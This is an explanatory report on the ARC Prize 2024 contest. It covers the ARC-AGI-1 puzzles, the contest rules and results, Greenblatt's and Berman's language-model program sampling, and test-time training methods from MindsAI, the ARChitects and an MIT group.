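# ARC Prize 2024 results and the rise of test-time training

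## The benchmark, the contest and the final scores

ARC Prize 2024 was a public competition to write software that solves ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles published in 2019 by François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library. Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched the contest with more than $1 million in prizes. It ran from 11 June to 10 November 2024 on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. During the contest, the best score on the hidden test puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5%, well short of the 85% required for the main prize. The standout method was test-time training, in which a system briefly retrains its model on each puzzle before answering.

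AI systems now come close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-1, according to *PotARCin* (2026), a study that reuses its puzzles. In 2024, GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, solved only about one puzzle in twenty when prompted directly.

### What the puzzles measure

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected to judging AI by its skill at a single activity such as chess. A person who plays chess well had to learn it, so the skill is evidence of a general ability to learn. The same inference fails for a program, because its developers can buy skill with enough training data or enough hand-written knowledge and end up with something that does nothing else. Chollet therefore defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The efficiency depends on the system's priors (what it knows at the start), its experience (how much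 practice it gets) and the generalisation difficulty (how far the test departs from the practice). Leaving out some weighting terms, the formula is:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

So if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up with more skill is the more intelligent.

ARC-AGI-1 was Chollet's attempt to measure this quantity. Every evaluation task is new, so neither the program nor its developer should be able to prepare for it. Each task comes with only a few examples, which limits the program's experience. The tasks assume only the "core knowledge" that some developmental psychologists think humans are born with, which includes basic geometry, small numbers, and the understanding that objects hold together and persist and that agents pursue goals. They don't assume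 language or facts about the world. Chollet also wanted it to be hard to generate practice tasks artificially. He was less successful at this, since the top-scoring team of 2024 trained partly on puzzles from its own generators.

A task has a few demonstration pairs, usually three, and one test input (occasionally two or three). Each pair shows an input grid and the correct output grid. Grids run from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells, in up to ten colours. The solver must work out the rule from the pairs and build the output for the test input, including its height and width. Only an exact match counts. Chollet's 2019 paper allowed three attempts at each test input, and the 2024 contest allowed two.

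Cole and Osman (2025), in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, give an easy example. In its demonstration pairs, every red cell in the input gains four yellow cells at its corners in the output, and every blue cell gains four orange cells along its sides. Cyan and magenta cells don't change. If the test input has one red, one blue and one cyan cell, well apart, the right answer copies all three, puts yellow at the four diagonal neighbours of the red cell, puts orange above, below, left and right of the blue one, and adds nothing around the cyan. A solver that places only seven of those eight new cells correctly gets no credit. A solver may also have to combine the demonstrations, because a pair with no blue cell doesn't show how blue cells change.

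The best 2024 entries used language models. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. A program can show it a task by writing each grid as rows of digits, with one digit per colour. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. In ordinary use, called frozen inference, the weights stay fixed while the model answers, so it can learn about a new puzzle only from the prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a narrower set of examples.

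### Task sets and earlier scores

By the time of the contest ARC-AGI-1 had four sets of tasks.

| Set | Tasks | Who could see them | Use in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | Anyone | Practice; easier than the others |
| Public evaluation | 400 | Anyone | Second score on the public leaderboard |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100 | Organisers, and commercial models under test | Ranking on the public leaderboard |
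| Private evaluation | 100 | Organisers only | Kaggle scores and prizes |

Human scores on ARC depend a good deal on who is tested. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, report that two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks, but concede that the organisers never measured a proper human baseline for the hidden sets. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, tested 1,729 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, on the 800 public tasks. Each person saw about five tasks, and each task reached about ten people. On the public evaluation set, the average score was 60.2% within two attempts and 64.2% within three. A quarter of the participants on that set dropped out before finishing, so LeGris and colleagues put the two-attempt figure between 52.4% and 65.4%. Yet for 98.8% of the tasks, at least one person found the solution within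 three attempts. The organisers' slogan that ARC is easy for humans is therefore true in the sense that some ordinary person can solve almost any given task, but not in the sense that an ordinary person can solve almost all of them.

Machines scored much lower at first. The program that won the first Kaggle contest, held in 2020 with $20,000 in prizes, scored 20% on the private set. It used program synthesis, searching for a program that reproduced the demonstration pairs and then running that program on the test input. Two more contests followed in 2022 and 2023, and the record was 33% when the 2024 contest opened (the organisers sometimes give 34%). Over roughly the same period, Chollet and colleagues estimate, AI companies scaled up their base language models more than 10,000-fold. Chollet and Knoop took the contrast as evidence that progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI)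 had stalled. They define AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve open-ended problems.

### Rules and money

The prizes were for the Kaggle track. Each entry could run for up to 12 hours on one P100, an older Nvidia graphics processor, or about seven minutes per private task. Entries had no internet access, so they could not call GPT-4o or other commercial models, though teams could include models with downloadable weights. ARC Prize (2024), the nonprofit that Chollet and Knoop set up to run the contest, defended both limits the day after launch. Cutting off the internet made cheating and leaks harder. Limiting computing power followed from Chollet's definition, because a system that tries every possible program is not acquiring skill efficiently, whatever it scores. A few weeks later the organisers cut each team's daily limit from five entries to three to discourage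 overfitting, which means tuning a system to the particular test tasks in ways that do not carry over to others.

Many people still wanted to know how commercial models would do, and a second track, the public leaderboard, tested them. It allowed internet access and any model, at a cost of up to $10,000 per entry, or about 1,000 times the Kaggle computing budget. It paid no prizes. At first it scored entries on the public evaluation set and used the new semi-private set as a check. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reported the first results, in which the winning program from 2020 scored 39% on the public set but only 17% on the semi-private one. The organisers could not say how much of such gaps came from easier tasks, small samples, overfitting, or models that had already seen the public answers in their training data, so comparisons between scores from different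 sets are unreliable.

The advertised "$1,000,000+" covered more than prizes. In the autumn of 2024 ARC Prize's homepage listed a $600,000 grand prize and $125,000 in progress prizes, so competitors could win $725,000 at most. Another $150,000 was for reimbursing part of what entrants to the public leaderboard spent on commercial models, $75,000 was for improving the benchmark and $75,000 was for events, which brought the total to $1,025,000. Chollet and colleagues later gave the 2024 prizes as $1,100,000, which is $75,000 more than that total. The grand prize had grown since the earlier months of the contest. A couple of months after the launch, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell put it at $500,000 in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*.

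A team needed to score 85% on the private set to unlock the grand prize. ARC Prize initially presented that figure as the average human score on the public evaluation set, but withdrew the claim within a day because the studies behind it had tested people only on the easier training tasks. The organisers had considered setting the target at 95% to 100% and admitted that 85% was "somewhat arbitrary".

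### The results

When the contest closed, ARC Prize's *2024 Code Submissions Closed* (2024) counted 1,451 teams and 19,423 submissions. The winners' announcement in December, after the organisers had verified the leaderboard, put the numbers at 1,430 teams and 17,789 entries. These were the top scores on Kaggle:

| Place | Team | Private set | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | MindsAI | 55.5% | None |
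| 1 | the ARChitects | 53.5% | $25,000 |
| 2 | Guillermo Barbadillo | 40% | $10,000 |
| 3 | alijs | 40% | $5,000 |
| 4 | William Wu | 37% | $5,000 |
| 5 | PoohAI | 37% | $5,000 |

MindsAI, a team of Jack Cole, Mohamed Osman and Michael Hodel, won nothing because it chose not to release its code. The rules required winners to put fully reproducible code and methods into the public domain by 24 November, two weeks after entries closed. The decision meant giving up a first prize of $25,000. ARC Prize (2024) saw it as a sign of a flaw in its own incentives, which it called "not quite compatible" with well-funded research startups. The score is not in much doubt, since Kaggle ran the entry on the hidden tasks, but other researchers could not inspect or rerun the system. Cole and Osman, by then at the research company Tufa Labs, described their method in June 2025 and reported a higher score of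 58% on the same private set.

The public leaderboard finished like this:

| Entry | Semi-private set | Public evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| Jeremy Berman | 53.6% | 58.5% |
| MARA(BARC) + MIT | 47.5% | 62.8% |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 43% | 42% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 18% | 21% |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 21% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 5% | 9% |
| Google Gemini 1.5 | 4.5% | 8% |

The bottom four rows are commercial models answering directly, with one attempt each. Greenblatt's entry also used GPT-4o, but had it write and revise many candidate programs for every task, which raised the semi-private score from 5% to 43%. The second row is a joint entry from researchers at MIT and Cornell. It scored 62.8% on the public tasks, close to the average Mechanical Turk worker's 60.2%.

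ARC Prize said it was surprised that scores on the public leaderboard were no higher than those on Kaggle, despite the extra computing power. Chollet and colleagues later made the fairest comparison, on the same tasks, by running the ARChitects' system on the semi-private set, where it scored 56.0% against Berman's 53.6%. A difference that small could easily be luck, but Berman's thousandfold larger budget clearly did not give him a large lead.

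Papers could win separate awards without a high score. Li and colleagues took the first prize of $50,000 for combining induction (writing a program for the task) with transduction (predicting the output grid directly). Akyürek and colleagues won $20,000 for a study of test-time training, and Bonnet and Macfarlane won $5,000 for a method that searches a learned space of programs. These awards and the $50,000 for top scores made up the $125,000 in progress prizes. Five runners-up, including the ARChitects and Barbadillo, each received $2,500 on top of that total.

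### How much a two-point lead means

MindsAI finished two percentage points ahead of the ARChitects on a test of only 100 tasks. If those tasks are a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, a system that can solve a share p of the pool will score p on average, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/100). For MindsAI that is √(0.555 × 0.445/100), or about five percentage points, and it is practically the same for the ARChitects. The 95% confidence interval is about 46% to 65% for MindsAI and about 44% to 63% for the ARChitects.

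This slightly overstates the problem, because both teams faced the same 100 tasks and an easy draw would have helped them both. The gap between them comes only from tasks that one team solved and the other missed. The evidence for MindsAI is strongest if it solved everything the ARChitects solved plus two more tasks. Even then, if the teams were equally good, one team would solve both of those tasks and the other neither half the time, just as two coins land alike half the time. With any other overlap, the evidence is weaker. The ARChitects' score moved by 2.5 points, more than the gap between the teams, when the organisers switched from the private set to the semi-private one.

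The larger gaps are harder to attribute to chance. The ARChitects' lead of 13.5 points over Barbadillo is nearly two standard errors, even without adjusting for the shared tasks. The year's rise from 33% to 55.5% is more than three standard errors.

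## Ryan Greenblatt's program sampling with GPT-4o

On 17 June 2024, six days after the contest opened, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research announced that GPT-4o could solve half of a sample of the public evaluation tasks. Prompted directly, it solved 9% of that set. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) describes the method. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 Python programs for each task, and ordinary code ran them on the demonstration pairs to see which worked. The model's weights did not change. This is program synthesis, as in the winning entry of 2020, but with a language model proposing the programs.

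### How the method worked

GPT-4o could not read the colours from an image of a grid larger than 12 by 12 cells, and it did badly even at 8 by 8. Greenblatt therefore supplied every grid as text as well as an image. When the input and output had the same size, the text gave each cell a spreadsheet-style address such as B3 and listed the addresses that made up each connected shape. It also listed each shape as if it sat in the top-left corner, so that two copies in different places would have identical listings. The best version of the prompt added a list of the cells that changed between input and output. For the puzzle with red and blue cells described earlier, that list would give most of the rule, since it would show background cells turning yellow at the corners of each red cell and orange along the sides of each blue one.

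The prompt also contained several worked examples (few-shot prompting), which Greenblatt wrote by hand. Each one showed step-by-step reasoning from the grids to the rule, then a plan for the code, then the code itself. He used a different set of examples for tasks in which the grid changes size. A prompt was usually about 30,000 tokens (words and word fragments) long. GPT-4o then produced reasoning and a program for the new task about 5,000 times. The results varied because a language model generates text partly at random.

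Most of these programs were wrong, but some were nearly right. If fewer than 32 of a task's programs reproduced every demonstration pair, Greenblatt's code chose 12 nearly correct programs, mainly by how few cells they got wrong. It showed GPT-4o each program with its actual output and the correct output, and asked GPT-4o to fix it. GPT-4o made about 3,000 repair attempts per task, with the most attempts on the most promising program.

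Finally, Greenblatt ran the programs that fit all the demonstration pairs on the test input. A program can fit every pair and still have the wrong rule. For instance, it may mishandle a shape at the edge of the grid when no demonstration has one there. He therefore submitted the three output grids that the programs produced most often as his three attempts.

### What each part added

Greenblatt measured the score on 100 public evaluation tasks, separate from the ones used to adjust the prompts.

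| Version | Programs per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Images and a plain text grid | 1,024 | 25% |
| Cell addresses, shapes and separate prompts for size changes | 1,024 | 27% |
| The same with different examples | 1,024 | 28% |
| List of changed cells added | 1,024 | 30% |
| List of changed cells added | 2,048 | 34% |
| All of these programs combined | 5,120 | 37% |
| Combined, with revision | about 8,000 | 50% |

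The better prompts added only five points at a fixed number of programs, but getting the same gain from more sampling would have taken many more programs. Greenblatt estimated that the simplest prompt would need about 43,000 programs per task to reach 37%. Revision helped more, solving about a fifth of the remaining tasks. Without it, the best prompt would have needed about 100,000 programs to reach 50%. Greenblatt did not measure how much the step-by-step reasoning contributed.

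The 50% score has a standard error of five points, and it falls to 48% with the two attempts the contest allowed. On 100 of the easier training tasks, the method scored 72% with three attempts.

The project took six days and about $40,000, much of it spent on inefficient trial and error. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the same $40,000 next to Greenblatt's later verified score, but that is probably the cost of the whole project, since the rules capped a verified run at $10,000. In a comment on the Redwood Research blog, Greenblatt put the average response at 600 tokens, so 8,000 responses come to 4.8 million tokens per task. (The comment gives 480,000, which is a slip.)

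### The dispute over "state of the art"

In his title, Greenblatt claimed "SoTA" (state of the art), the best result so far. He was comparing his result with MindsAI's 34%, but that score was on the private set. Commenters pointed out that MindsAI's system scored 52% to 54% on the public evaluation set, slightly more than his did. Greenblatt accepted the correction, added a warning to the post, and wrote that he would not have claimed the record if he had known.

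Later that month ARC Prize verified a smaller run at 42% on the public evaluation set and 43% on the semi-private set. This run used 2,048 programs per task, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The drop from 50% to 42% on public tasks is about as large as expected. Greenblatt had found that each doubling of the number of programs added about three points, so using a quarter as many should lower the score by about six points, and allowing two attempts instead of three should lower it by another two. The result put Greenblatt at the top of the public leaderboard, but it did not show that his system was better than MindsAI's, which nobody had run on the semi-private tasks.

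The verified run also addressed a more serious worry, that leaked answers had inflated Greenblatt's score. The public tasks and their answers were on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so GPT-4o had very likely seen them in training. If his score had depended on remembered answers, it should have dropped on the unpublished tasks, but it rose by a point. With 400 public and 100 semi-private tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 5.5 points, so leaked answers are unlikely to have added more than about ten points, though they could have added less. ARC Prize suspected that the public tasks were also easier, which would make a large effect from leakage even less likely.

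### How many programs would 85% take?

Greenblatt's best prompt scored 34% with 2,048 programs, before revision. If every doubling adds three points, the score with k programs is:

score before revision ≈ 34 + 3 × log₂(k ÷ 2,048)

If revision continues to solve a fifth of the remaining tasks, a final score of 85% requires 81.25% before revision, because a fifth of the remaining 18.75% is 3.75%. Going from 34% to 81.25% would take 15.75 doublings of the number of programs, to about 113 million per task. Without revision, reaching 85% would take 17 doublings, to about 268 million.

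The organisers reached nearly the same figure. Their technical report on the contest, *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), estimated that an approach like Greenblatt's would need about 100 million programs per task and cost millions of dollars for 100 tasks. The cost could be much higher. The leaderboard allowed $10,000 for running 2,048 programs on each of 500 tasks, which is about a million programs at a cent each. At that price, 100 million programs for each of 100 tasks would cost $100 million.

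The organisers relied on Greenblatt's curve too, so the agreement on 100 million is not independent confirmation. The estimate is also very sensitive to the slope. It is about a billion programs at 2.5 points per doubling and about 24 million at 3.5. Greenblatt expected the trend to break down within ten more doublings, well before it reached 85%.

### What the result shows about language models

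Chollet had argued that language models are not really learning when they answer a prompt, because their weights are frozen. Greenblatt replied that anyone who accepts the 50% result has to give up one of three claims:

- Scoring 50% on these tasks requires at least a little learning about each task.
- Choosing the best of about 6,000 programs does not count as learning.
- Current language models never learn while answering.

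Picking the best of 6,000 random Python programs would solve almost no ARC tasks, so in Greenblatt's method GPT-4o must have used the demonstration pairs to get close to the right program. Researchers call this use of examples in-context learning.

Chollet explained the success differently. When he released the benchmark in 2019, he had suggested that a neural network could guide a search through possible programs, and he thought Greenblatt had built such a system. He called it "neurosymbolic", meaning that it combines a neural network with software that follows explicit rules, in this case the Python interpreter. Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, objected that people solve these puzzles by considering a few possibilities, not by testing thousands. Chollet argued there that language models mostly retrieve programs they have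 memorised. As an example, he said that models could decode a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, only when the shift was common online.

Greenblatt answered that if any use of a Python interpreter makes a system neurosymbolic, the claim that such systems are necessary is not very interesting. Human programmers would also do much worse without an interpreter. A commenter replied that a language model could still disprove the claim by solving the tasks and writing out the grids directly. Later in the contest, systems that did so scored above 50%, but they retrained their weights on each task, so they don't refute Chollet's point about frozen models.

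The organisers' better argument concerns the first of Greenblatt's three claims. According to Chollet and colleagues, the entries to the 2020 contest together solved 49% of the private tasks, mostly by brute-force search, so a score of 43% or 50% does not by itself prove learning. But those programs searched through operations that people had chosen for these puzzles, whereas GPT-4o wrote in a general-purpose language and needed far fewer attempts. When a sceptic on the Redwood Research blog asked for a good score with fewer than 500 programs, Greenblatt reported 36% with about 256, using an improved version. That is hard to explain unless GPT-4o was extracting much information from the examples.

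Other critics thought the intelligence was mostly Greenblatt's. He had worked out how to describe the grids, sorted the tasks into two kinds and written the examples, and none of that work would carry over to a different sort of problem. Greenblatt accepted part of the credit but compared the work to teaching, and predicted that the score would be close to zero with GPT-2 or GPT-3 instead. His measurements can't show how to divide the credit, because even the simplest version in the table used handwritten examples.

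Greenblatt called GPT-4o "very dumb" and agreed with a critic that solving ARC-AGI this way would not indicate general intelligence. He doubted that the benchmark tracked general intelligence well, since a few days of work on prompts could raise the score enormously without helping on more important tasks. He preferred tests of whether AI can do the work of research scientists and engineers. He concluded from the result that progress had not stalled, contrary to what Chollet and Knoop believed, and that larger language models would eventually solve ARC-AGI along with many other benchmarks.

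### The forecasts

Greenblatt's post included five forecasts. He used the typical Mechanical Turk worker as a yardstick and guessed that such a person would score about 70% on the public evaluation set. (LeGris and colleagues later measured 64.2% with three attempts, the number Greenblatt used.)

| Forecast, June 2024 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Three top engineers with a year, $10 million of computing and the ability to fine-tune GPT-4o could beat the typical worker for under $100 per task | 70% |
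| The same team could reach 85% | 35% |
| Greenblatt's method would beat the typical worker if run on a next-generation model with much better vision | 60% |
| The same combination would reach 85% | 30% |
| Next-generation models would substantially advance the score | 80% |

In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, according to a statement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). Greenblatt then judged his forecasts "pretty reasonable", if slightly too cautious about AI progress. He counted the last one as correct. On the first, he noted that o3 matched typical workers at about $20 per task, probably with much less ARC-specific work than he had allowed for. This is indirect evidence, because OpenAI had not run the experiment he described. o3 passed 85% only with far more computing power than $100 per task would buy, but Greenblatt thought he should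 probably still have given a probability above 35%. He had not expected OpenAI to target the benchmark specifically, and lost some play money betting on it.

### Jeremy Berman's evolutionary version

Greenblatt led the public leaderboard until the end of the contest, when Jeremy Berman, a startup founder, scored 53.6% on the semi-private set. Berman's system, described in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, kept Greenblatt's basic design, including one of his prompts and a similar mix of images and text. The main changes were switching to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and adding repeated rounds of revision. Berman's system wrote at most 500 programs per task, about a quarter as many as Greenblatt's verified run.

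The system worked like a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps the best candidates in each generation and makes variations on them. Sonnet first wrote up to 250 programs. If none fit every demonstration pair, it wrote ten revisions of each of the ten best. Two smaller generations followed. The system ranked programs first by how many pairs they solved completely, then by how many cells they got right in the others.

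Ranking programs this way can discard useful ideas. If 30 programs solve only the first two pairs and another solves only the third, the ten best will all fail the third pair. Berman therefore ran a second track in which each prompt combined several parent programs, including at least one that solved each pair, if any did, so that Sonnet could merge their ideas.

Berman tested whether extra generations helped on 60 training tasks, with 200 programs per task. Writing them all at once solved 42 tasks, and writing them in four generations of 50 solved 45, a difference that could easily be chance. Berman also pointed out that 19 of the 45 solutions came from the later generations, but this is weak evidence that those generations helped, because writing all 200 programs at once solved nearly as many tasks.

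The switch from GPT-4o to Sonnet probably mattered more. On its own, Sonnet scored 14% on the semi-private set, and GPT-4o scored 5%. Berman's single batch of 200 programs, without revision, solved 70% of his training tasks. Greenblatt had reported 47% on training tasks with 128 programs from GPT-4o, and needed about 8,000 programs and a round of revision to reach 70% with two attempts. The comparison is rough because the tasks sampled and the prompts differed, but the gap is much larger than the one between Berman's one-generation and four-generation runs.

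## Test-time training in MindsAI, the ARChitects and the MIT study

The systems from MindsAI, the ARChitects and a group at MIT briefly trained a language model on the demonstration pairs of the test puzzles, changing its weights. The model then wrote out the answer grid directly, without first writing a program. Greenblatt and Berman had kept their language models' weights fixed and used their computing power to write more programs.

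### How the method works

The MIT study, by Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*, sets out the general procedure. A system begins with a trained model whose weights are θ₀. It builds a small training set D(d) from one test task d, trains the model on that set, and answers the task with the resulting weights θ_d. Then it throws θ_d away and returns to θ₀ for the next task. Training starts from θ₀ and looks for the weights that make the total loss small:

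θ_d ≈ argmin over θ of Σ L(t; θ), summed over the practice tasks t in D(d)

The loss L is high when the model gives the correct output grids a low probability. For a practice task with K demonstration pairs (x₁, y₁) to (x_K, y_K) and a final pair to predict, it is:

L(t; θ) = −Σ log p(yₙ | x₁, y₁, …, xₙ; θ) − log p(y_final | x₁, y₁, …, x_K, y_K, x_final; θ)

The sum runs from n = 2 to K, skipping the first output because nobody could work out the rule from one input grid alone.

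The practice tasks come from the puzzle's own demonstration pairs, so training never uses the answer to the real test input. If a puzzle has three pairs, A, B and C, the system can hide the output of A and train the model to predict it from B and C, then do the same for B and for C. These three "leave-one-out" tasks become six because the two remaining pairs can come in either order, and 48 with the eight symmetries of a square (leaving it alone, three rotations and four reflections). There are also 3.6 million ways to permute ten colours, so a system uses only a sample of the possible versions. Akyürek and colleagues used at most 250 per puzzle.

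These augmentations are safe only if the system changes every grid in a task in the same way. In the puzzle with red and blue cells, a colour swap might produce a version where green cells gain grey corners. The model can't solve that version by memorising that red goes with yellow, so it has to use the demonstrations. Leaving a pair out can also create a bad practice task. If only pair B contains a blue cell and B is left out, the model can't learn from A and C what blue cells do.

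An early form of test-time training appeared in 1992, when Léon Bottou and Vladimir Vapnik proposed fitting a separate model for each test input, using the training examples closest to it. Yu Sun and colleagues introduced the modern version for image recognition in 2020. Their test images had no labels, so they trained the model on a task that didn't need them, such as predicting how far an image had been rotated. ARC suits the method better because each puzzle comes with a few solved examples. Akyürek and colleagues class test-time training as transductive learning, an established term for methods that learn from the test data, but ARC researchers usually use "transduction" to mean predicting the output grid without writing a program.

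### MindsAI

Chollet and colleagues first saw test-time training used on ARC in 2023, when Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman applied it. An early version of their approach won that year's contest, and MindsAI held the record of 33% when the 2024 contest began.

The system in Cole and Osman's 2025 paper uses LongT5, a language model that reads the whole puzzle before it writes anything. As it reads, its internal representation of an early grid can include information from later ones. GPT-style models of similar size, which process text strictly from left to right, did substantially worse in Cole and Osman's tests. Before the contest, the team trained the model on code, ordinary language tasks and many artificial puzzles. For some of these puzzles, the model had to name the functions that generated the puzzle as well as predict the output. At test time, the system updated all the model's weights,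 which Cole and Osman considered the simplest and most reliable choice.

The system also used augmentation when it answered. It rotated or reflected the puzzle, had the model predict the output, and then reversed the transformation on the prediction. It repeated this for several versions of the puzzle and submitted the most common grids. This voting helps because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, while correct ones are identical.

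Cole and Osman measured both techniques on the 100 private tasks, with two hours on one P100 processor:

| LongT5 model | Training on ARC-like data | Direct answer | Voting | Test-time training and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | About 10% of the data | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| Base | All of the data | 5% | 13% | 39% |
| Large | About 10% of the data | 10% | 18% | 26% |

For the base model, voting multiplied the score by 2.6, and adding test-time training tripled it again. (These gains appear in the paper's abstract as boosts of 260% and 300%, but those figures are ratios, and the increases are 160% and 200%.) The experiment did not include test-time training without voting, so the threefold gain applies only to a system that already uses voting. The contest entry was more developed than the system in this experiment. According to Chollet and colleagues, it used a model from Salesforce's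 T5 series that MindsAI had trained on the public evaluation tasks as well as artificial ones.

Without test-time training, the large model beat the base model despite seeing a tenth of the data, but with test-time training the base model won easily. Cole and Osman conclude that extensive practice on ARC-like puzzles prepares a model to learn at test time. That may be right, but the models differed in size as well as training data, and a larger model gets through fewer training steps in two hours. They reply that the small model, which trains fastest, also gained less than the base model. The small model went from 5 tasks to 12, a 2.4-fold gain, which is too close to the base model's threefold gain to settle the question with such small numbers.

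Cole and Osman suggest two reasons why test-time training works. First, it can correct a mistaken reading of the puzzle. In one of their examples, the answer is the colour of the only line that crosses no others, but a solver might at first think that the thinnest line matters. Training on the demonstrations penalises that mistake wherever the two rules give different answers. Second, it can make the model more precise. A model may have the right rule and still get a cell or two wrong, which earns no credit. Cole and Osman's scores don't show which effect is larger.

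### The ARChitects

The ARChitects, Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, adapted a left-to-right Nvidia model with 8 billion parameters, as they describe in *The LLM ARChitect*. An ordinary language model may merge several neighbouring digits into one token, which hides the individual cells. The team cut the model's vocabulary from more than 120,000 tokens to 64 so that each cell was one token.

Next they trained the model on ARC-like puzzles. Their main source was RE-ARC, a set of programs by MindsAI's Michael Hodel that generate unlimited new examples of the 400 public training tasks. They added the public evaluation tasks and ConceptARC, a collection of 176 similar puzzles. A later version also trained on 200,000 puzzles written with the help of language models, for about 531,000 training examples in total. That version scored 56.5% on the private set but finished running after the deadline.

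The winning entry split the hidden tasks into two halves and trained one LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, on each half. Chollet and colleagues, by contrast, describe test-time training as making a different variant of the model for each task. The entry's training used the two T4 processors that Kaggle offered as an alternative to the P100, and took about 5 hours and 20 minutes of the 12 allowed. Franzen and colleagues found that training separately for each task raised the score slightly, but not enough to justify the extra time. They adopted per-task training in their follow-up paper.

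#### Searching for candidate grids

A language model writes a grid one cell at a time, and the probability of the whole grid is the product of the probabilities of its cells. Always choosing the most likely color for the next cell can miss the most likely grid. Suppose the model gives 60% to red and 40% to blue for one cell. After red, it gives 50% to each of two colors for a later cell, while after blue it gives 100% to a single color for every remaining cell. The two grids with red then have a probability of 30% each and the one with blue has 40%, but a program that always picks the most likely next color will choose red.

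The ARChitects' program instead followed each branch until its probability fell below a threshold, then backed up and tried another (a depth-first search). With a threshold of 9%, it would find all three grids in this example. At that threshold, it can return at most 11 grids per version of a puzzle, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. The program ran this search on up to 16 augmented versions of each puzzle and pooled the results.

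#### Choosing between them

To pick two answers, the system calculated each candidate's probability under several augmentations and multiplied the results. A wrong grid may look plausible in only one orientation. The model reads row by row, so a vertical line is scattered through the text, but it becomes one unbroken run when the puzzle is turned on its side. Suppose a wrong candidate has a probability of 70% upright and 1% sideways, while the right one has 30% both ways. The wrong one has the higher average, but the right one has the higher product (9% against 0.7%).

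Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025), in *Product of Experts with LLMs*, give a mathematical reason for multiplying. Let P be the true distribution over answers and Pⱼ the model's distribution under augmentation j, translated back to the original orientation. Let Q be the geometric mean of all m distributions, divided by a constant Z so that its probabilities add up to 1. Then:

KL(P ‖ Q) = (1/m) Σ KL(P ‖ Pⱼ) + log Z, where log Z ≤ 0

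KL divergence measures how far a distribution is from the true one. The formula shows that Q is at least as close to the true distribution as the augmented versions are on average, and closer whenever those versions disagree. It does not guarantee that Q is closer than the best single version. In their experiment, choosing candidates by the product of their probabilities scored 71.6%, choosing by the average scored 66.6%, and choosing by the highest single probability scored 63.5%.

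#### What each step added

The 2025 paper added the parts one at a time and tested them on all 400 public evaluation tasks. This version trained first on RE-ARC alone, to avoid what the paper calls "conceptual leakage" from artificial puzzles that resemble the test, and then separately on each task.

| Version | 3-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Prior training only | 14.9% | 18.3% |
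| Test-time training added | 40.9% | 44.5% |
| 16 augmented versions when answering | 52.9% | 62.5% |
| Choice by product of probabilities | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| Depth-first search | 61.4% | 71.6% |

For the larger model, test-time training added 26 points and the later steps added 27, so test-time training accounts for only about half of the improvement. These gains may also depend on the order of the steps, since the later ones might have added less to a model that had not trained on the puzzle.

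A wider search would not have helped much. Lowering the threshold from 9% to 0.5% made the search take more than eight times as long. It raised the share of tasks with a correct candidate from 76.0% to 83.5%, but the final score rose only to 71.8% because the system also had many more wrong grids to reject.

### The MIT experiments

Akyürek and colleagues did the most to measure the effect of each part of test-time training. They tested variations of the method on 80 public evaluation tasks, 20 from each of four difficulty levels. They used a 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama that they had already trained on ARC-like puzzles, then trained a new LoRA adapter for each task. The numbers below are tasks solved out of 80.

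| Version | Tasks solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| No test-time training | 5 |
| Full method | 29 |
| No augmentation | 13 |
| Each pair as a separate example, with no demonstrations | 18 |
| One adapter shared by all tasks | 22 |
| Loss on the final output only | 26 |
| Lower-precision model to save memory | 26 |

The full method raised the score from 6% to 36%. Removing augmentation hurt most, with 16 fewer tasks solved. Replacing the leave-one-out format with isolated pairs led to 11 fewer. With isolated pairs, the model had to learn the rule purely through its weights, whereas the leave-one-out format also trains it to use demonstrations in the prompt. Sharing one adapter across tasks led to seven fewer solved tasks, which is persuasive only if the two versions otherwise solved nearly the same tasks. The differences of three tasks could easily be chance.

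The abstract's claim of up to six times the accuracy comes from this small model and these 80 tasks. On the full public evaluation set, an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 18.3% to 47.1%, a factor of about 2.6. The headline score of 53.0% came from applying the MIT method to a model that Li and colleagues had trained. That model had already scored 39.3% with their simpler form of test-time training, so the rise to 53.0% reflects the improvement in method rather than the full effect of test-time training.

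Adding Li and colleagues' program-writing model brought the score to 61.9%. The model that predicted grids directly had originally solved only 42.2% of the tasks that the program writer solved, but the MIT method raised this to 73.5%. Akyürek and colleagues concluded that explicit search through programs is not the only way to solve such puzzles. The increased overlap supports their conclusion, though writing programs was still useful, since combining the systems added nine points.

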